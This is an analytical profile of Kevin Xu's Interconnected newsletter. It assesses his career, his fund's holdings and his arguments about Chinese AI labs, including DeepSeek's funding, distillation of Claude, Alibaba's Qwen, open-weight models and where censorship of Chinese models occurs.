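# Kevin Xu's Interconnected newsletter: his analysis of Chinese AI labs, open-source AI and US-China technology policy

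## Who Kevin Xu is and what Interconnected publishes

Kevin Xu is a technology investor and the author of Interconnected, a newsletter about technology, business and US-China relations. He started it in February 2020 and for more than three years published every post in both English and Chinese. Before that, he had worked in the Obama administration and at a Chinese database start-up. He later led international expansion at GitHub, and since late 2023 he has run an investment business, Interconnected Capital. Much of his writing is now about how Chinese AI labs work, why many of them give their models away, and how American chip restrictions affect them. In Interconnected's *Self Re-Introduction* (2024), he put his readership at more than 10,000 subscribers, including at least seven national governments.

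Training an AI model produces a very large set of numbers, called weights, and anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model. An open-weight model is one whose developer posts the weights for download, even if the training data and code stay private. Xu usually calls such models "open source", though strictly that term applies to software whose licence lets anyone use, study, change and share it. A closed model stays on its owner's computers, and customers use it through an app or an API, which lets their own software send the model requests for a fee. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot AI release open-weight models, while ByteDance, which created TikTok, keeps its main models closed.

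The licence determines what users may do with downloaded weights. The MIT and Apache 2.0 licences are called permissive because they let users do almost anything, including sell the weights inside a commercial product without sharing the revenue, as long as they keep the copyright notice and licence text. Apache 2.0 also explicitly grants patent rights and requires people who alter files to mark the changes.

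Export controls are government rules on what companies may sell abroad. The American controls relevant here cover advanced chips and the machines and software used to make them. *The Future of China's Semiconductor Industry*, published in American Affairs, recounts that officials in the first Trump administration tightened these controls because American companies dominated chip design software and other essential tools, which gave Washington leverage over Chinese firms. Washington has at times also restricted access to AI models. In summer 2026, the White House banned Anthropic's Fable model for 18 days.

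### Career

Xu moved from China to Canada as a child, went to high school in California and studied international relations at Brown University. He worked for the first Obama presidential campaign and then, according to Interconnected's *Re-Introduction*, spent a few years at the Commerce Department and the White House. In *Q3 2024 Clock Starts Anew*, Xu (2024) says he was in Charlotte, North Carolina, on election day in 2008 and in the West Wing on election day in 2012. The Commerce Department administers export controls, but Xu says he worked in press and communications. That work taught him how Washington sells a policy, which is useful to a commentator, but it didn't give him experience writing or enforcing chip rules.

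He then studied law at Stanford, from 2014 to 2017 according to The New Stack, and took computer science courses there. Afterward he joined PingCAP, the company behind the open source database TiDB, to build its business outside China. His slides from September 2018 give his title as General Manager of U.S. (Xu, 2018), and a December case study from the Cloud Native Computing Foundation lists him as General Manager of Global Strategy and Operations (CNCF, 2018). He still held that post in July 2019, when he gave an interview for The New Stack's *How PingCAP's TiKV Is Set to Process Transactions* (2019). After PingCAP he invested in young companies, partly through the venture firm OSS Capital.

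GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where programmers store and share code, hired Xu in May 2021 as senior director for international expansion strategy, a job he announced in *The New Interconnected, Zhang Yiming's Resignation* (Xu, 2021). He stayed a little over two years. Around December 2023, he told Interconnected readers that he had left to start a fund and a paid edition of the newsletter. The present fund's record begins on 1 October 2024, after he raised money from friends and family and sold his earlier positions.

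### The newsletter

Xu wrote in two languages to counter mistrust between American and Chinese readers. In Interconnected's *Why Write a Bilingual English-Chinese Tech Blog*, from about May 2020, he argued that Americans and Chinese increasingly discounted anything that reached them in the other side's language, and that faceless institutions made the problem worse because no particular person answered for what they published. A single named author writing the same thing in both languages would at least give readers someone to hold responsible, which he called "information accountability". He gave the example of his article defending the video-call company Zoom. Some English-speaking readers distrusted the article merely because a Chinese version existed. Some of them wrote to him, and he says the suspicion faded once they knew who he was.

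By December 2024 he was writing in Chinese only occasionally, which he blamed on the workload, probably some laziness, and the quality of machine translation.

Xu describes the newsletter's subject as the overlap between builders (entrepreneurs and engineers), operators (business managers), investors and regulators. In practice, he asks what each group wants from a technology before he asks what a government intends by it. An early example is Interconnected's *Open Source in China*, from spring 2020. The first part covers the technology giants, the start-ups and their financiers, and individual programmers. In it, Xu traces Tencent's decision to publish some of its code to a reputation-damaging 2010 fight with the security company Qihoo 360. The second part sets out what the market wants and then what the government wants. Xu disclosed that he had worked with PingCAP and another of the start-ups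 he discussed.

Another early piece shows why Xu's numbers need checking. His first column for The Wire China, a magazine on Chinese business, was *China's Semiconductor Future: What Can $1.4 Trillion Buy?*, published in October 2020. It opens by saying that the Chinese government had committed that sum to its domestic semiconductor industry over five years. That is almost certainly wrong. Capri (2021), in *China's Microchip Ambitions*, calls the $1.4 trillion a digital infrastructure plan, and Bloomberg's *Biden Will Need More Than $52 Billion to Counter China in Chips* describes it as a six-year pledge for chips, artificial intelligence, autonomous driving and similar sectors. Xu also argued that American sanctions had made self-reliance in chips a matter of survival for China, which doesn't depend on the figure.

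In 2020 and 2021 Xu wrote mostly about cloud computing, open source, chips and the regulation of companies such as Alibaba. He gradually shifted his focus to AI labs. In 2024 he still wrote about batteries, Berkshire Hathaway and the presidential debates as well, but by 2025 he was writing about DeepSeek and its rivals every few weeks.

Xu published twice a week at first and weekly from May 2021. The paid edition costs $100 a year. Interconnected lists 44 posts for 2025, 19 of them paid, and 18 for January to June 2026, six of them paid. The free posts therefore give most of his public argument, but they leave out some pieces, such as a July 2025 post on the export control debate and the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market.

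### What his evidence consists of

Xu argues from experience more than most commentators do. When Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, resigned as chief executive in 2021, Xu dismissed analysts who thought Beijing was behind it. He argued that Zhang was an introverted engineer who knew what he was bad at. Xu admitted a bias towards founders and operators, and conceded that his explanation might be no better than the ones he was attacking. He was right to concede this, because someone who has managed teams can say that a tired founder might well resign, but there could have been political pressure too. His experience is most useful on open source businesses, since he worked for one that sold a database whose code it gave away. None of the jobs he lists was at an AI lab.

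His second source is material in Chinese. He used a planning document from China's industry ministry for Interconnected's *Can You Nationalize Open Source*, and he has published his own translations of speeches by Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, and Morris Chang, the founder of the chipmaker TSMC. This is the easiest part of his work to check, because other readers of Chinese can consult the originals. Although a ministry's plan is good evidence of what officials hoped for, it is rather weak evidence of why a company later did something similar.

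The newest material comes from a trip. From 26 April to 4 May 2026 Xu travelled through four Chinese cities with a group of AI writers and researchers from the United States and Britain. In Interconnected's *ChinAI Mood* (2026) he names the organisations where he spent time:

- Moonshot AI, DeepSeek, Z.ai, MiniMax, 01.ai and RWKV
- Alibaba Cloud, ByteDance's Seed, Xiaomi's MiMo and Ant Group's Inclusion AI
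- Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research

He estimates that the group talked to researchers from about 85% of China's leading labs. That figure depends on which labs count as leading, and his list includes neither Tencent nor Baidu. Still, few outsiders have had as much access in so short a time. Many of the people he met were doctoral students on one- or two-year internships with full access to their lab's data and computers, so he often heard from people doing the research themselves.

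Xu also heard details that labs don't put in press releases. Some labs told him they divide their processors 3:1:1 between research, the main training run and the refinement that follows it, and labs disagreed about whether to keep releasing their largest models. Because the conversations were private, Xu reports them as composites and attributes almost nothing to a particular lab. Readers can't tell whether a remark came from one company or six, or check it with the company.

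Another member of the group, a British analyst of Chinese AI, writes more bluntly about the visit's limits in Lingua Sinica's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs*. The analyst warns that the hosts were doing their best to make a good impression, that the visitors usually met only a few people at each company, and that formal conference rooms were unsuitable for sensitive questions. A Chinese newspaper quoted an unnamed host who called the visit a good opportunity to spread the influence of Chinese models overseas. Xu says the group did not press anyone about smuggled chips, out of politeness.

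Two conversations on the trip are enough to show that Chinese labs disagree about open models, but not how common each view is. One intern had never heard of a government instruction, but that is poor evidence that none exists. The travellers' accounts agree on many points, such as researchers' joking definition of human-level AI as AI that could replace them, but the travellers were often in the same rooms, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Xu had called the shortage of computing power the labs' most immediate obstacle to growth. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), a separate account written after an AI conference in China that summer, describes the shortage as a "managed condition rather than a crisis", though the labs still wanted more advanced chips.

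### The fund and its holdings

Interconnected Capital is a long-only fund, so it buys shares hoping they will rise and generally does not bet against companies. Xu looks for what he calls the "picks and shovels" of AI, the suppliers of equipment and infrastructure. In his 2025 annual letter, published in Interconnected (2026), he says he considers the technology first, then geopolitics, then the company, and finally the price. He took on 18 outside investors during 2025 and does not disclose how much money he manages. He also says in the letter that he was right about one of the three areas he had picked as opportunities for 2025.

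The letter for the first half of 2026, in Interconnected (2026), contains his positions at 30 June, without their sizes:

| Company | Position | Main business |
|---|---|---|
| Intel | Shares | Processors and chip manufacturing |
| Applied Materials | Shares and put options | Chipmaking machines |
| Nebius | Shares | Rented computing power for AI |
| Ciena | Shares | Networking equipment |
| Ouster | Shares | Laser sensors |
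| Arm | Put options | Processor designs |

A put option gains value when the share price falls. Xu describes his puts as hedges, a form of insurance, though the list includes puts on Arm but no Arm shares. It also includes no Chinese companies. Interconnected's *Q1 2026 Performance Update* (2026) lists WeRide, a Chinese developer of self-driving cars, among his positions on 31 March, but it was no longer among them by the end of June.

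Xu also doesn't own shares in any developer of AI models. He says he avoids investing in the model layer because it is the "most dynamic and confusing" part of the industry, but he follows it closely because it affects everything else. He therefore has no disclosed stake in the Chinese labs he writes about, such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, or in their American rivals.

His policy views concern companies he has invested in. Export controls are the clearest example, because Applied Materials sells machines to Chinese chipmakers. A Hoover Institution (2026) list of news stories includes a House bill from early April to ban the sale of key chipmaking equipment to China. A ban would reduce the company's sales and looser rules would help it, but since Xu holds both shares and puts, it isn't clear which outcome would pay him more. Intel sells processors in China and also stands to gain from American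 efforts to make more chips at home. Ouster has large Chinese competitors, so restrictions on Chinese hardware could help it.

His opposition to a ban on open-weight models is less directly linked to the fund's holdings. People who download a large model usually need to rent computers to run it, and Nebius rents out such computers. A ban might remove some of those customers, or they might switch to closed models that also run on rented computers. Xu published six posts with Nebius in the title between February 2025 and February 2026, and the company was one of the fund's two largest holdings for part of that time. He also tracks local bans on new data centres, which could affect Nebius, Ciena and Intel all at once, on a public dashboard. He says this research led directly to investment decisions.

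None of this makes his arguments wrong, and readers can weigh the positions because he publishes them himself. However, the June letter was still the newest one on Interconnected's home page in mid-November 2026, and he may have bought or sold any of these shares since that letter.

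## How he explains the behaviour of Chinese AI labs

When a Chinese lab does something surprising, Xu asks who pays for it, what data it has and which competitors worry it before he considers the Chinese government's role. A small example is the timing of DeepSeek's release of R1, the reasoning model that made it famous. R1 came out on 20 January 2025, the day of Donald Trump's inauguration, and some commentators thought the date was a deliberate provocation. In Interconnected's *China's Structural Advantage in Open Source AI*, Xu pointed out that Chinese New Year was about a week away and that engineers across China wanted to finish their work before the holiday. He had also told ChinaTalk, in *DeepSeek*, that the lab released its previous model, V3, on the day after Christmas, which is a terrible date for getting headlines in the West.

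### DeepSeek's money

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that trades by algorithm, and Liang Wenfeng founded both. On 3 January 2025, a few weeks before most people had heard of DeepSeek, Xu published a post on three advantages he thought almost no other lab had.

The first was that DeepSeek didn't need to earn money. Liang had looked for venture capital in 2023, but investors didn't want to pay for pure research towards AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can). High-Flyer paid instead, and the lab used computing power from the 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips that the fund had bought for trading before US export controls began. Xu thought the benefit was mainly organisational, because DeepSeek's researchers could try out their hunches without having to compete for chips with a sales team that needed them to serve customers.

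DeepSeek also ran its own data centre, so its engineers knew exactly how their machines worked. OpenAI relied on Microsoft's data centres and Anthropic on Amazon's. In Xu's view, DeepSeek's two advantages produced a third, great skill at getting performance out of limited hardware. For V3, the engineers stored many numbers in an 8-bit format, which is less precise than the usual 16 or 32 bits but uses less memory. They also wrote software to balance traffic between the fast links inside each server and the slower links between servers, so that chips spent less time waiting for one another.

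The final training run cost about $6 million in chip time, but that figure leaves out most of what DeepSeek spent. In an issue of the ChinaTalk newsletter that reprinted part of Xu's post, the American AI researcher Nathan Lambert estimated that running DeepSeek for a year cost closer to $500 million, or even more than $1 billion. Lambert noted that outsiders didn't know whether DeepSeek owned or rented its chips, whereas Xu had stated as a fact that it ran its own servers.

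Xu returned to the subject in Interconnected on 16 January 2026, admitting that rivals had overtaken DeepSeek's models in capability, price and openness. He now called the lab's lack of a business model its only enduring advantage. He added that a lab without investors has no valuation, so its staff have less paper wealth to be jealous of. High-Flyer could afford the arrangement because it had made more than $700 million in profit in 2025. Xu predicted that if Liang ever let outside investors in, "what made DeepSeek DeepSeek would be ruined for good". He didn't think special voting rights for a founder would prevent this, because investors would still eventually expect large returns.

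Five months later Liang let them in. In April, Caixin Global reported a rumour that Tencent and Alibaba were in talks to invest at a valuation that could exceed $20 billion. The round closed in mid-June at more than $7 billion. Dina reported in *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure* (2026) that Liang had put in a controlling share himself. He contributed about 20 billion yuan, according to China Money Network's *DeepSeek Nears $12 Billion Funding Round Supported by Tencent and CATL* (2026). Other investors included the battery maker CATL, the retailer JD.com and China's national AI investment fund.

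The second round was messier. *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026) reports that in July DeepSeek told prospective investors it was suspending the deal, days after comments attributed to Liang about US-Chinese competition had spread online. Talks had resumed by early October, and *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* (Peng, 2026) cites reports that put the round at anywhere from $12 billion to $15 billion. The deal appeared in China's company register on 17 November. TMTPost's *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地* describes a new partnership that holds 17.265% of DeepSeek on behalf of 31 investors, and puts the round at about 105.5 billion yuan. If the partnership paid that whole sum for its stake, DeepSeek is worth about 611 billion yuan, or roughly $90 billion. DeepSeek had not revealed details as of 20 November, according to Yicai Global's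 *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026).

The individual contributions to the second round come from a report in The Information, which 杨 (2026), in *DeepSeek千亿融资细节曝光*, summarised in Chinese.

| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Completed | Mid-June 2026 | Registered 17 November 2026 |
| Total | About 51 billion yuan | About 105.5 billion yuan |
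| Tencent | 10 billion yuan | 10 billion yuan |
| CATL and its chairman | 5 billion yuan | 10 billion yuan |
| Share from state investors | 2% | 27% |

DeepSeek had also begun to earn substantial revenue. *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company took in 475 million yuan ($70.7 million) in the first seven months of 2026, about ten times its revenue for all of 2025, and lost 715 million yuan. DeepSeek had hired banks to prepare for a possible listing in Shanghai. The Information reported in July that its annualised revenue was near $500 million. Annualised revenue is normally a recent month's sales multiplied by twelve, so if both figures are right, about half of the seven-month total came in a single month. Either sales rose very suddenly or one of the figures is wrong. In either case, a lab with fast-growing sales and plans for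 a listing has a business model, so the advantage that Xu called enduring lasted less than half a year after he said so.

Xu had made a more accurate forecast in January 2025, when he told ChinaTalk that DeepSeek had a good chance of keeping its structure for "at least another year or two". It kept it for about 17 months. He guessed that looser export controls might end it, because DeepSeek would then need a lot of money quickly to buy chips. The reported reasons are different. The Information says that DeepSeek decided to raise money because it was alarmed by Anthropic's powerful Mythos model, while analysts quoted by Caixin Global pointed to the delay of the V4 model and the departure of several core researchers. The departures are a problem for Xu's argument that doing without a valuation keeps a lab harmonious. Without a valuation, a lab also has no shares of known value to offer people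 whom richer companies are trying to hire. His guess about chips fits the second round better, since DeepSeek reportedly doubled its fundraising target partly because the price of Nvidia's best chips kept rising.

It's too early to say whether the money has ruined anything. According to The Decoder, Liang told investors before the first round that basic research came ahead of short-term profit and that he would keep building open models. Tech Buzz China's *DeepSeek’s Bet That Efficiency Can Compete With Scale* estimates that he supplied roughly 40% of that round, and the second-round investors hold their stakes only through the partnership. These arrangements protect his control, but Xu worried about what investors expect, and a stock market listing would add much more pressure of that kind than anything has so far. The rise in state money is also a problem for explanations that put funding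 before nationality, because if government-owned companies supply a quarter of a funding round, the government is one of the funders.

Xu doesn't seem to have replied to any of this. None of the posts listed on Interconnected up to November 2026 has a title about the fundraising, though he may have discussed it in a post about something else.

### Data and distillation

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of violating its terms of service by using more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models to improve their own. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation, or adversarial distillation when it violates the other company's terms. Many people in Washington took the accusation as evidence about China as a whole. Xu visited all three labs that spring and in June offered a narrower explanation in Interconnected.

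Xu argues that the labs copied from Claude to get data, especially examples of a strong model reasoning through a task, which are useful for teaching a model skills such as coding. The three accused labs are all independent. Labs inside big technology companies, such as Alibaba's Qwen, ByteDance's Seed and Xiaomi's MiMo, can draw on data from their parents' products, much as Google can use YouTube to train Gemini. Independent labs have no such source, and they can't easily buy good data in China either, because the country has no equivalent of the American companies that pay engineers and consultants to write and grade training examples. One team told Xu that it had tried Chinese vendors and found the quality poor. Copying was a shortcut, taken out of near desperation and "probably some laziness too".

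Xu concludes that a complete cut-off would hurt the two kinds of lab very differently. Moonshot, for example, accounted for about 3.4 million of the exchanges. In *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, published in his newsletter Interconnects (unrelated to Xu's), Lambert guesses that each exchange contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. That makes 34 to 85 billion tokens, compared with 20 billion in a dataset that Lambert's team used to refine its Olmo 3 model. After a cut-off, Moonshot would have to replace that data with examples written by its own researchers or by vendors, and its next model would probably arrive later or be worse at the tasks in question. Xu expects the damage to be temporary because he thinks Chinese vendors will start selling training data, a low-margin business that is easy to enter, once labs are willing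 to pay.

Xu thinks ByteDance's Seed would hardly be affected because it would still have its parent's enormous supply of video. This half of his argument is weaker, because videos don't teach a model to repair software, and Xu himself says the distilling labs want reasoning examples. Big companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba can have their own staff to label data, according to *Notes from inside China's AI labs*, which Lambert wrote for Interconnects after the same trip. That is a better reason to think Seed would cope. But this advantage comes more from money than from a parent's products, and DeepSeek, with about 156.5 billion yuan from two funding rounds, could now hire such staff too.

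The list of accused labs also fits the theory less neatly than Xu suggests. He counts Z.ai and StepFun as independent, but Anthropic named neither. DeepSeek accounted for only about 150,000 exchanges, roughly 1% of the total. Lambert thinks this was probably the work of a small team and too little to matter for DeepSeek's next model. The pattern therefore depends mostly on Moonshot and MiniMax. Lambert's rival explanation is that labs that can't get enough chips buy answers from someone else's model as a way to get more computing power. Big-tech labs are short of chips too, so they would have the same motive. Xu concedes that they may be distilling without being caught.

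Xu is more convincing when he denies that distillation is peculiar to Chinese labs. Elon Musk testified that his company xAI had partly distilled OpenAI's models, and Interconnects' *The distillation panic* notes that Nvidia's Nemotron models are largely distilled from Chinese open-weight ones. The American start-up Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its Inkling model, according to Fortune (2026). Nvidia and Thinking Machines used models that anyone can download, which is different from breaking a competitor's terms, but labs in both countries evidently use other labs' models as a source of data. xAI is harder for Xu to explain, because Musk also controls the social network X and so had another source of data.

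### His change of mind about China's data

In June 2025 Xu had written that Chinese labs enjoyed "quite the data advantage". He gave two reasons for it and rejected the usual one, that China has many people and little privacy. First, Chinese factories and other industries produce a lot of high-quality data about real problems. Second, Chinese labs could use the rest of the world's internet as well as the Chinese internet, which they had almost to themselves because American labs had chosen to stay out of that market. He already had doubts about the second reason, because censors keep deleting Chinese web pages and companies such as Tencent keep what their users write inside their own apps, where other labs can't easily collect it.

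A year later he called China's data advantage a myth. He wrote in Interconnected that China has "no advantage whatsoever" for large general-purpose models. He still thought China was ahead in data on manufacturing and supply chains, but he no longer counted the Chinese internet as a benefit. He also added that China lacks good data vendors, which he had learned on his trip.

The two positions are closer than their wording suggests, because they concern somewhat different kinds of data. In 2025 Xu was thinking mostly of text that could be collected and industrial records. By 2026 he was thinking of expert-made examples of office work and programming, which labs need to build agents. The later view is better supported, since Lambert heard much the same from the labs. However, Lambert was travelling in the same group as Xu, and he stopped short of saying that China has no data industry. Xu also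 attacked the idea of a Chinese data advantage as other people's misconception without mentioning that he had defended a version of it.

### Would tolerating distillation keep a rival behind?

Xu suggests at the end of the June 2026 post that if the aim is to keep China behind, it may be wise to allow some distillation, because a student model "can never be more capable than the teacher model". This goes against policy in Washington. In May, Lambert had relayed a slightly different version of the argument, that labs relying heavily on distillation will never learn the techniques they would need to take the lead, and that cutting them off might force them to learn.

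The claim about students and teachers is wrong as a general rule. Lambert's counterexample is Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, which for a time was ahead of the larger Claude Opus, in large part because Anthropic had distilled it so well from versions of Opus. A lab can filter out the teacher's wrong answers, for instance by running the code it wrote, so that the student learns only from its better work. It can also combine several teachers, or use the strong model to mark the student's attempts, since recognising a good solution is often easier than producing one. After that, the student can keep improving through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and training rewards its successes.

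Reinforcement learning is also the main difficulty for the version about addiction. The student model has to generate its own attempts, so the lab needs its own training systems, and Lambert judges from Chinese labs' published research that theirs are excellent. He adds that using another model's answers well is a research problem, since they sometimes make the student worse. A lab that distils therefore learns a good deal in the process. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released five months after Anthropic's accusation, came close to the leading closed models in coding. Nolan reports that the legal technology company Harvey built a model on K3 that beat Anthropic's Fable 5 on complex legal tasks. If K3 was partly distilled from Claude, a model built on it has already outperformed a newer Claude model in one field.

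Xu's suggestion is also hard to reconcile with the rest of his post. If only a few independent labs depend on distillation, then tolerating it can hold back only those labs, not ByteDance or Alibaba. He partly acknowledges this in his last lines, where he says smart and hardworking human students do end up surpassing their teachers, whether or not the teacher keeps teaching.

The US government takes the opposite view. According to Sokhansanj's *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (2026), a White House memorandum in April warned of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" by Chinese entities, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a bill that month, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, that would allow sanctions. The disagreement is partly about time. Lambert accepts that a cut-off would give American labs a short-term lead, and an official who thinks the next two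 years will be decisive may reasonably take that lead and worry about China's long-term progress later. But the government's case is also incomplete, because, as Sokhansanj notes, nobody knows how much distillation contributes to the best Chinese models, and DeepSeek built some of them while apparently doing little of it. He wants the government's AI testing centre to find out before Congress writes tougher rules.

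### Alibaba and Qwen

Xu's favourite story about rivalry is set around the Lunar New Year of 2025. When DeepSeek released R1, its progress shocked Alibaba's AI team. The team cancelled everyone's holiday travel, and people slept on the office floor until they had a competitive model ready. Alibaba released Qwen 2.5 Max on 28 January, the eve of the New Year. The source is Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, who told the story at a conference in Paris about five months later. Tsai has an obvious reason to talk about how hard his staff work, but the release date supports his account. Xu concludes that DeepSeek worried Alibaba more than it worried OpenAI or Meta. He thinks competition is a large part of what drives Chinese AI companies forward, so he dismisses speculation that Beijing will one day make them pool their resources.

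Lin Junyang had led Alibaba's Qwen team since 2022 and in 2025, at 32, became the youngest employee to reach his rank at the company, according to a timeline from Caixin Global (2026). He resigned publicly on X in early March 2026, just after his team had released a set of small open models. The free opening of Xu's *Alibaba's AI Drama* (2026), published on 4 March, gives a commercial explanation. Xu thought Alibaba was reorganising to copy the success of Google's cloud business, which had grown by 48% in a year with the help of Google's Gemini models.

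Two weeks later Xu (2026) went further, writing in *"Death" of Qwen and the "Hundred Claws War"* that "Qwen, as we know it, is dead." Alibaba had combined its chip division, Qwen researchers and AI apps into a single group called Alibaba Token Hub, led by Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, with a target of $100 billion in revenue over five years. The company's new earnings report mentioned open source only once, in a remark about past downloads. Xu had expected Alibaba's commitment to open models to last at least another quarter or two. He rejected rumours that officials had ordered the change, noting that Premier Li Qiang had promised support for open source in a major speech that same month, though officials could still have given a private instruction.

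Xu mostly explains what Alibaba did after Lin left. Other reports explain why he left, and they put more weight on office politics. *Qwen AI Head's Departure Is Linked to Intense Internal Race, Insider Says* (Lu, 2026) cites a source who said that Alibaba sets different teams to work on the same important project, and that Lin had been competing with the AI scholar Steven Hoi. In *Something is afoot in the land of Qwen*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) said he had heard, but couldn't confirm, that Alibaba had put a researcher from Google's Gemini team in charge of Qwen. These accounts are compatible with Xu's, because a company that wants to copy Gemini might well hire from Gemini and upset its own people by doing so.

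Xu may have written Qwen off too soon. In October, Peng reported that Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, was telling Europeans that open source was their best opportunity in AI. That would be an odd thing for him to say if Alibaba had given up on open source.

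## Why Chinese labs release open models, and his case against banning them

Xu published *Chinese Open Source: A Definitive History* in Interconnected in March 2026, partly to answer people who see Chinese open-weight models as a government scheme to flood the world with cheap goods. He argues that companies and volunteers spent about two decades learning to use, write and publish open source software, and that the government did not back it until 2021.

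### Two decades of practice

By 2008 Alibaba was the largest database customer in Asia. It ran on IBM servers, Oracle databases and EMC storage, which cost more every year and still couldn't grow fast enough for its shopping site. Jack Ma hired Wang Jian from Microsoft's research lab in Asia and gave him a billion yuan a year to get rid of all three suppliers. Alibaba's engineers moved to ordinary servers and to MySQL, an open source database, and switched off the last IBM machine in 2013. Oracle came to own MySQL during the project, so patriotism had little to do with the switch.

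Kaiyuanshe ("open source society") is Xu's main example of the volunteers. It dates from 2014 and admits only individuals, so no company can control it. Its members taught Chinese programmers open-source etiquette, such as how to propose a change to a stranger's code, and helped write a bilingual licence in 2019. Xu credits them for how skilfully DeepSeek, Qwen and Moonshot's Kimi team handle licences and online communities. That link is a guess, since he quotes nobody from the labs to support it and only wonders whether Moonshot's founder ever attended a Kaiyuanshe webinar.

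The government's main step in this history was a 2021 industry ministry plan that mentioned open source 27 times and called for two or three communities with "global influence" by 2025. It's hard to see the plan as a blueprint for DeepSeek. The only project the ministry named was Huawei's operating system. The six candidates Xu picked in Interconnected at the time included two databases, an operating system and self-driving software, but no language model.

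Official interest began before 2021, however. Xu mentions that the ministry chose a national rival to GitHub in August 2020, and that the government backed a software foundation that Huawei helped set up that year, after Washington blacklisted the company. *Open code, closed system*, published by the Warsaw research institute OSW, dates the leadership's interest to 2015, when Beijing told large technology companies to develop open source software for military uses. It also cites a 2016 plan that treated open code as the main driver of software innovation. Like Xu, it dates the first concrete action plan to 2021.

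The larger disagreement is about what happened after DeepSeek's success. In Interconnects' *On China's open source AI trajectory*, Lambert guessed that AI had been a fringe issue for Beijing until then. In July 2025 the government approved its "AI+" plan, which gives local officials goals for producing open models. In a joint report from November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party go much further, calling open-weight distribution a deliberate strategy to make other countries dependent. They also say state investment funds and subsidised computing power are helping the leading developers sustain heavy losses.

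Both accounts can be right, because companies can start a practice for their own reasons and a government can later adopt it and pay to keep it going. Xu's history is good evidence of how the practice began, but much weaker evidence of whether the labs could afford to continue it without state money.

### How giving a model away pays

Xu thinks Chinese labs give their models away mainly because they need customers abroad. China's growth target for 2026 was the lowest since 1991, and many foreign buyers distrust Chinese products. Free downloads get around some of that distrust because foreign engineers can test a model on their own machines without signing a contract. If the model works well, the lab gains a reputation and can then sell a convenient hosted version. When the open source agent program OpenClaw became popular in early 2026, Moonshot and MiniMax were among the first to offer it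 ready to use on their own platforms.

In his June 2025 Interconnected post, Xu added that open models help a lab that is behind. They attract outside developers and make it harder for the leader to charge high prices, which he thinks is also why Meta released its Llama models. They also help labs hire academics, who are used to publishing their work. In China, researchers often move between universities and companies. Zhejiang University, where DeepSeek's founder studied, requires researchers who want promotion to spend time at companies the university has invested in.

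Xu drew much of this from Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley. Xu also listed expertise as a Chinese advantage. China produces a large share of the world's AI researchers, and specialists from its factories and biotech companies can tell a lab what a good answer looks like when it trains a model by reinforcement learning. This helps explain why Chinese models are good, but it doesn't explain why they are open, because ByteDance can hire from the same universities and industries and keeps its main models closed.

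Recent evidence on adoption supports the first half of Xu's commercial argument. The House committees found that American businesses choose Chinese models because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), Airbnb told the committees that it runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States, and that one assistant handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts.

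The same investigation found that neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer. Alibaba may gain some prestige when Airbnb uses Qwen, but it earns nothing. Xu had predicted in January 2025 that Chinese cloud companies would benefit very little from Western businesses that download their models.

Nobody knows how common such use is. Lambert quoted the venture investor Martin Casado, who estimated an 80% chance that a start-up in his portfolio was using a Chinese open model, but this was one investor's impression. The House committees admit that much of the use is hard to track, because a company can download a model, adapt it and rename it.

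Some labs now want large users to pay. Willison (2026) notes in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2 only required very large commercial users to display the model's name. The K3 licence restricts businesses that sell access to the model once their revenue passes $20 million a year. The House committees see this change as a sign that the open releases were a trap. Xu's account would also lead one to expect it, from a company that has found an audience and needs an income.

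### Where the censorship happens

In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg told the podcaster Joe Rogan that DeepSeek's model would not discuss Xi Jinping and would deny that the Tiananmen Square massacre happened. Kevin Xu tested this claim for Interconnected's *Was Zuck Right about Chinese AI Models* by putting one question about 1989 and one about Xi Jinping to two Chinese models in three places.

| Where the model ran | DeepSeek | Qwen |
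|---|---|---|
| His laptop | Answered both | Answered both |
| The developer's own chatbot | Refused both | Answered on 1989; error message on Xi Jinping |
| Nebius's data centres in Europe | Refused on 1989; gave an official-sounding answer in Chinese on Xi Jinping | Answered both |

Xu concluded that the censorship happens "in the cloud layer", so a Western company could avoid it by downloading the model and running it on its own servers or on a service such as Nebius, whose shares his fund has owned. He admitted that he spent less than an hour on the test while watching his newborn.

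His results don't fit the conclusion. DeepSeek refused to answer on Nebius, which had no obvious reason to hide what happened in 1989. The copy on his laptop was DeepSeek-V2, which was older than the V3 model getting attention at the time. Later that year, *R1dacted* (2025) documented censorship in DeepSeek's R1 when researchers ran it locally, so at least some of the censorship is in the weights.

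A better version of Xu's argument is that users can remove the censorship in Chinese models. The American company CTGT trained a new model on answers from DeepSeek V4 Flash and compared the two on 152 pairs of prompts. Albergotti (2026) reports in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* that the original model's answer denied there was evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, while the new model's answer described "internment-type facilities". CTGT tested only one pair of models. It also sells customised models, though none derived from Chinese ones.

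Xu also expected censorship to remain a handicap for Chinese AI abroad, but it has been a fairly minor one. ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* argues the opposite of Xu's view. Airbnb's use of Qwen suggests that censorship matters little to some businesses because few of their customers ask about sensitive topics such as the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown.

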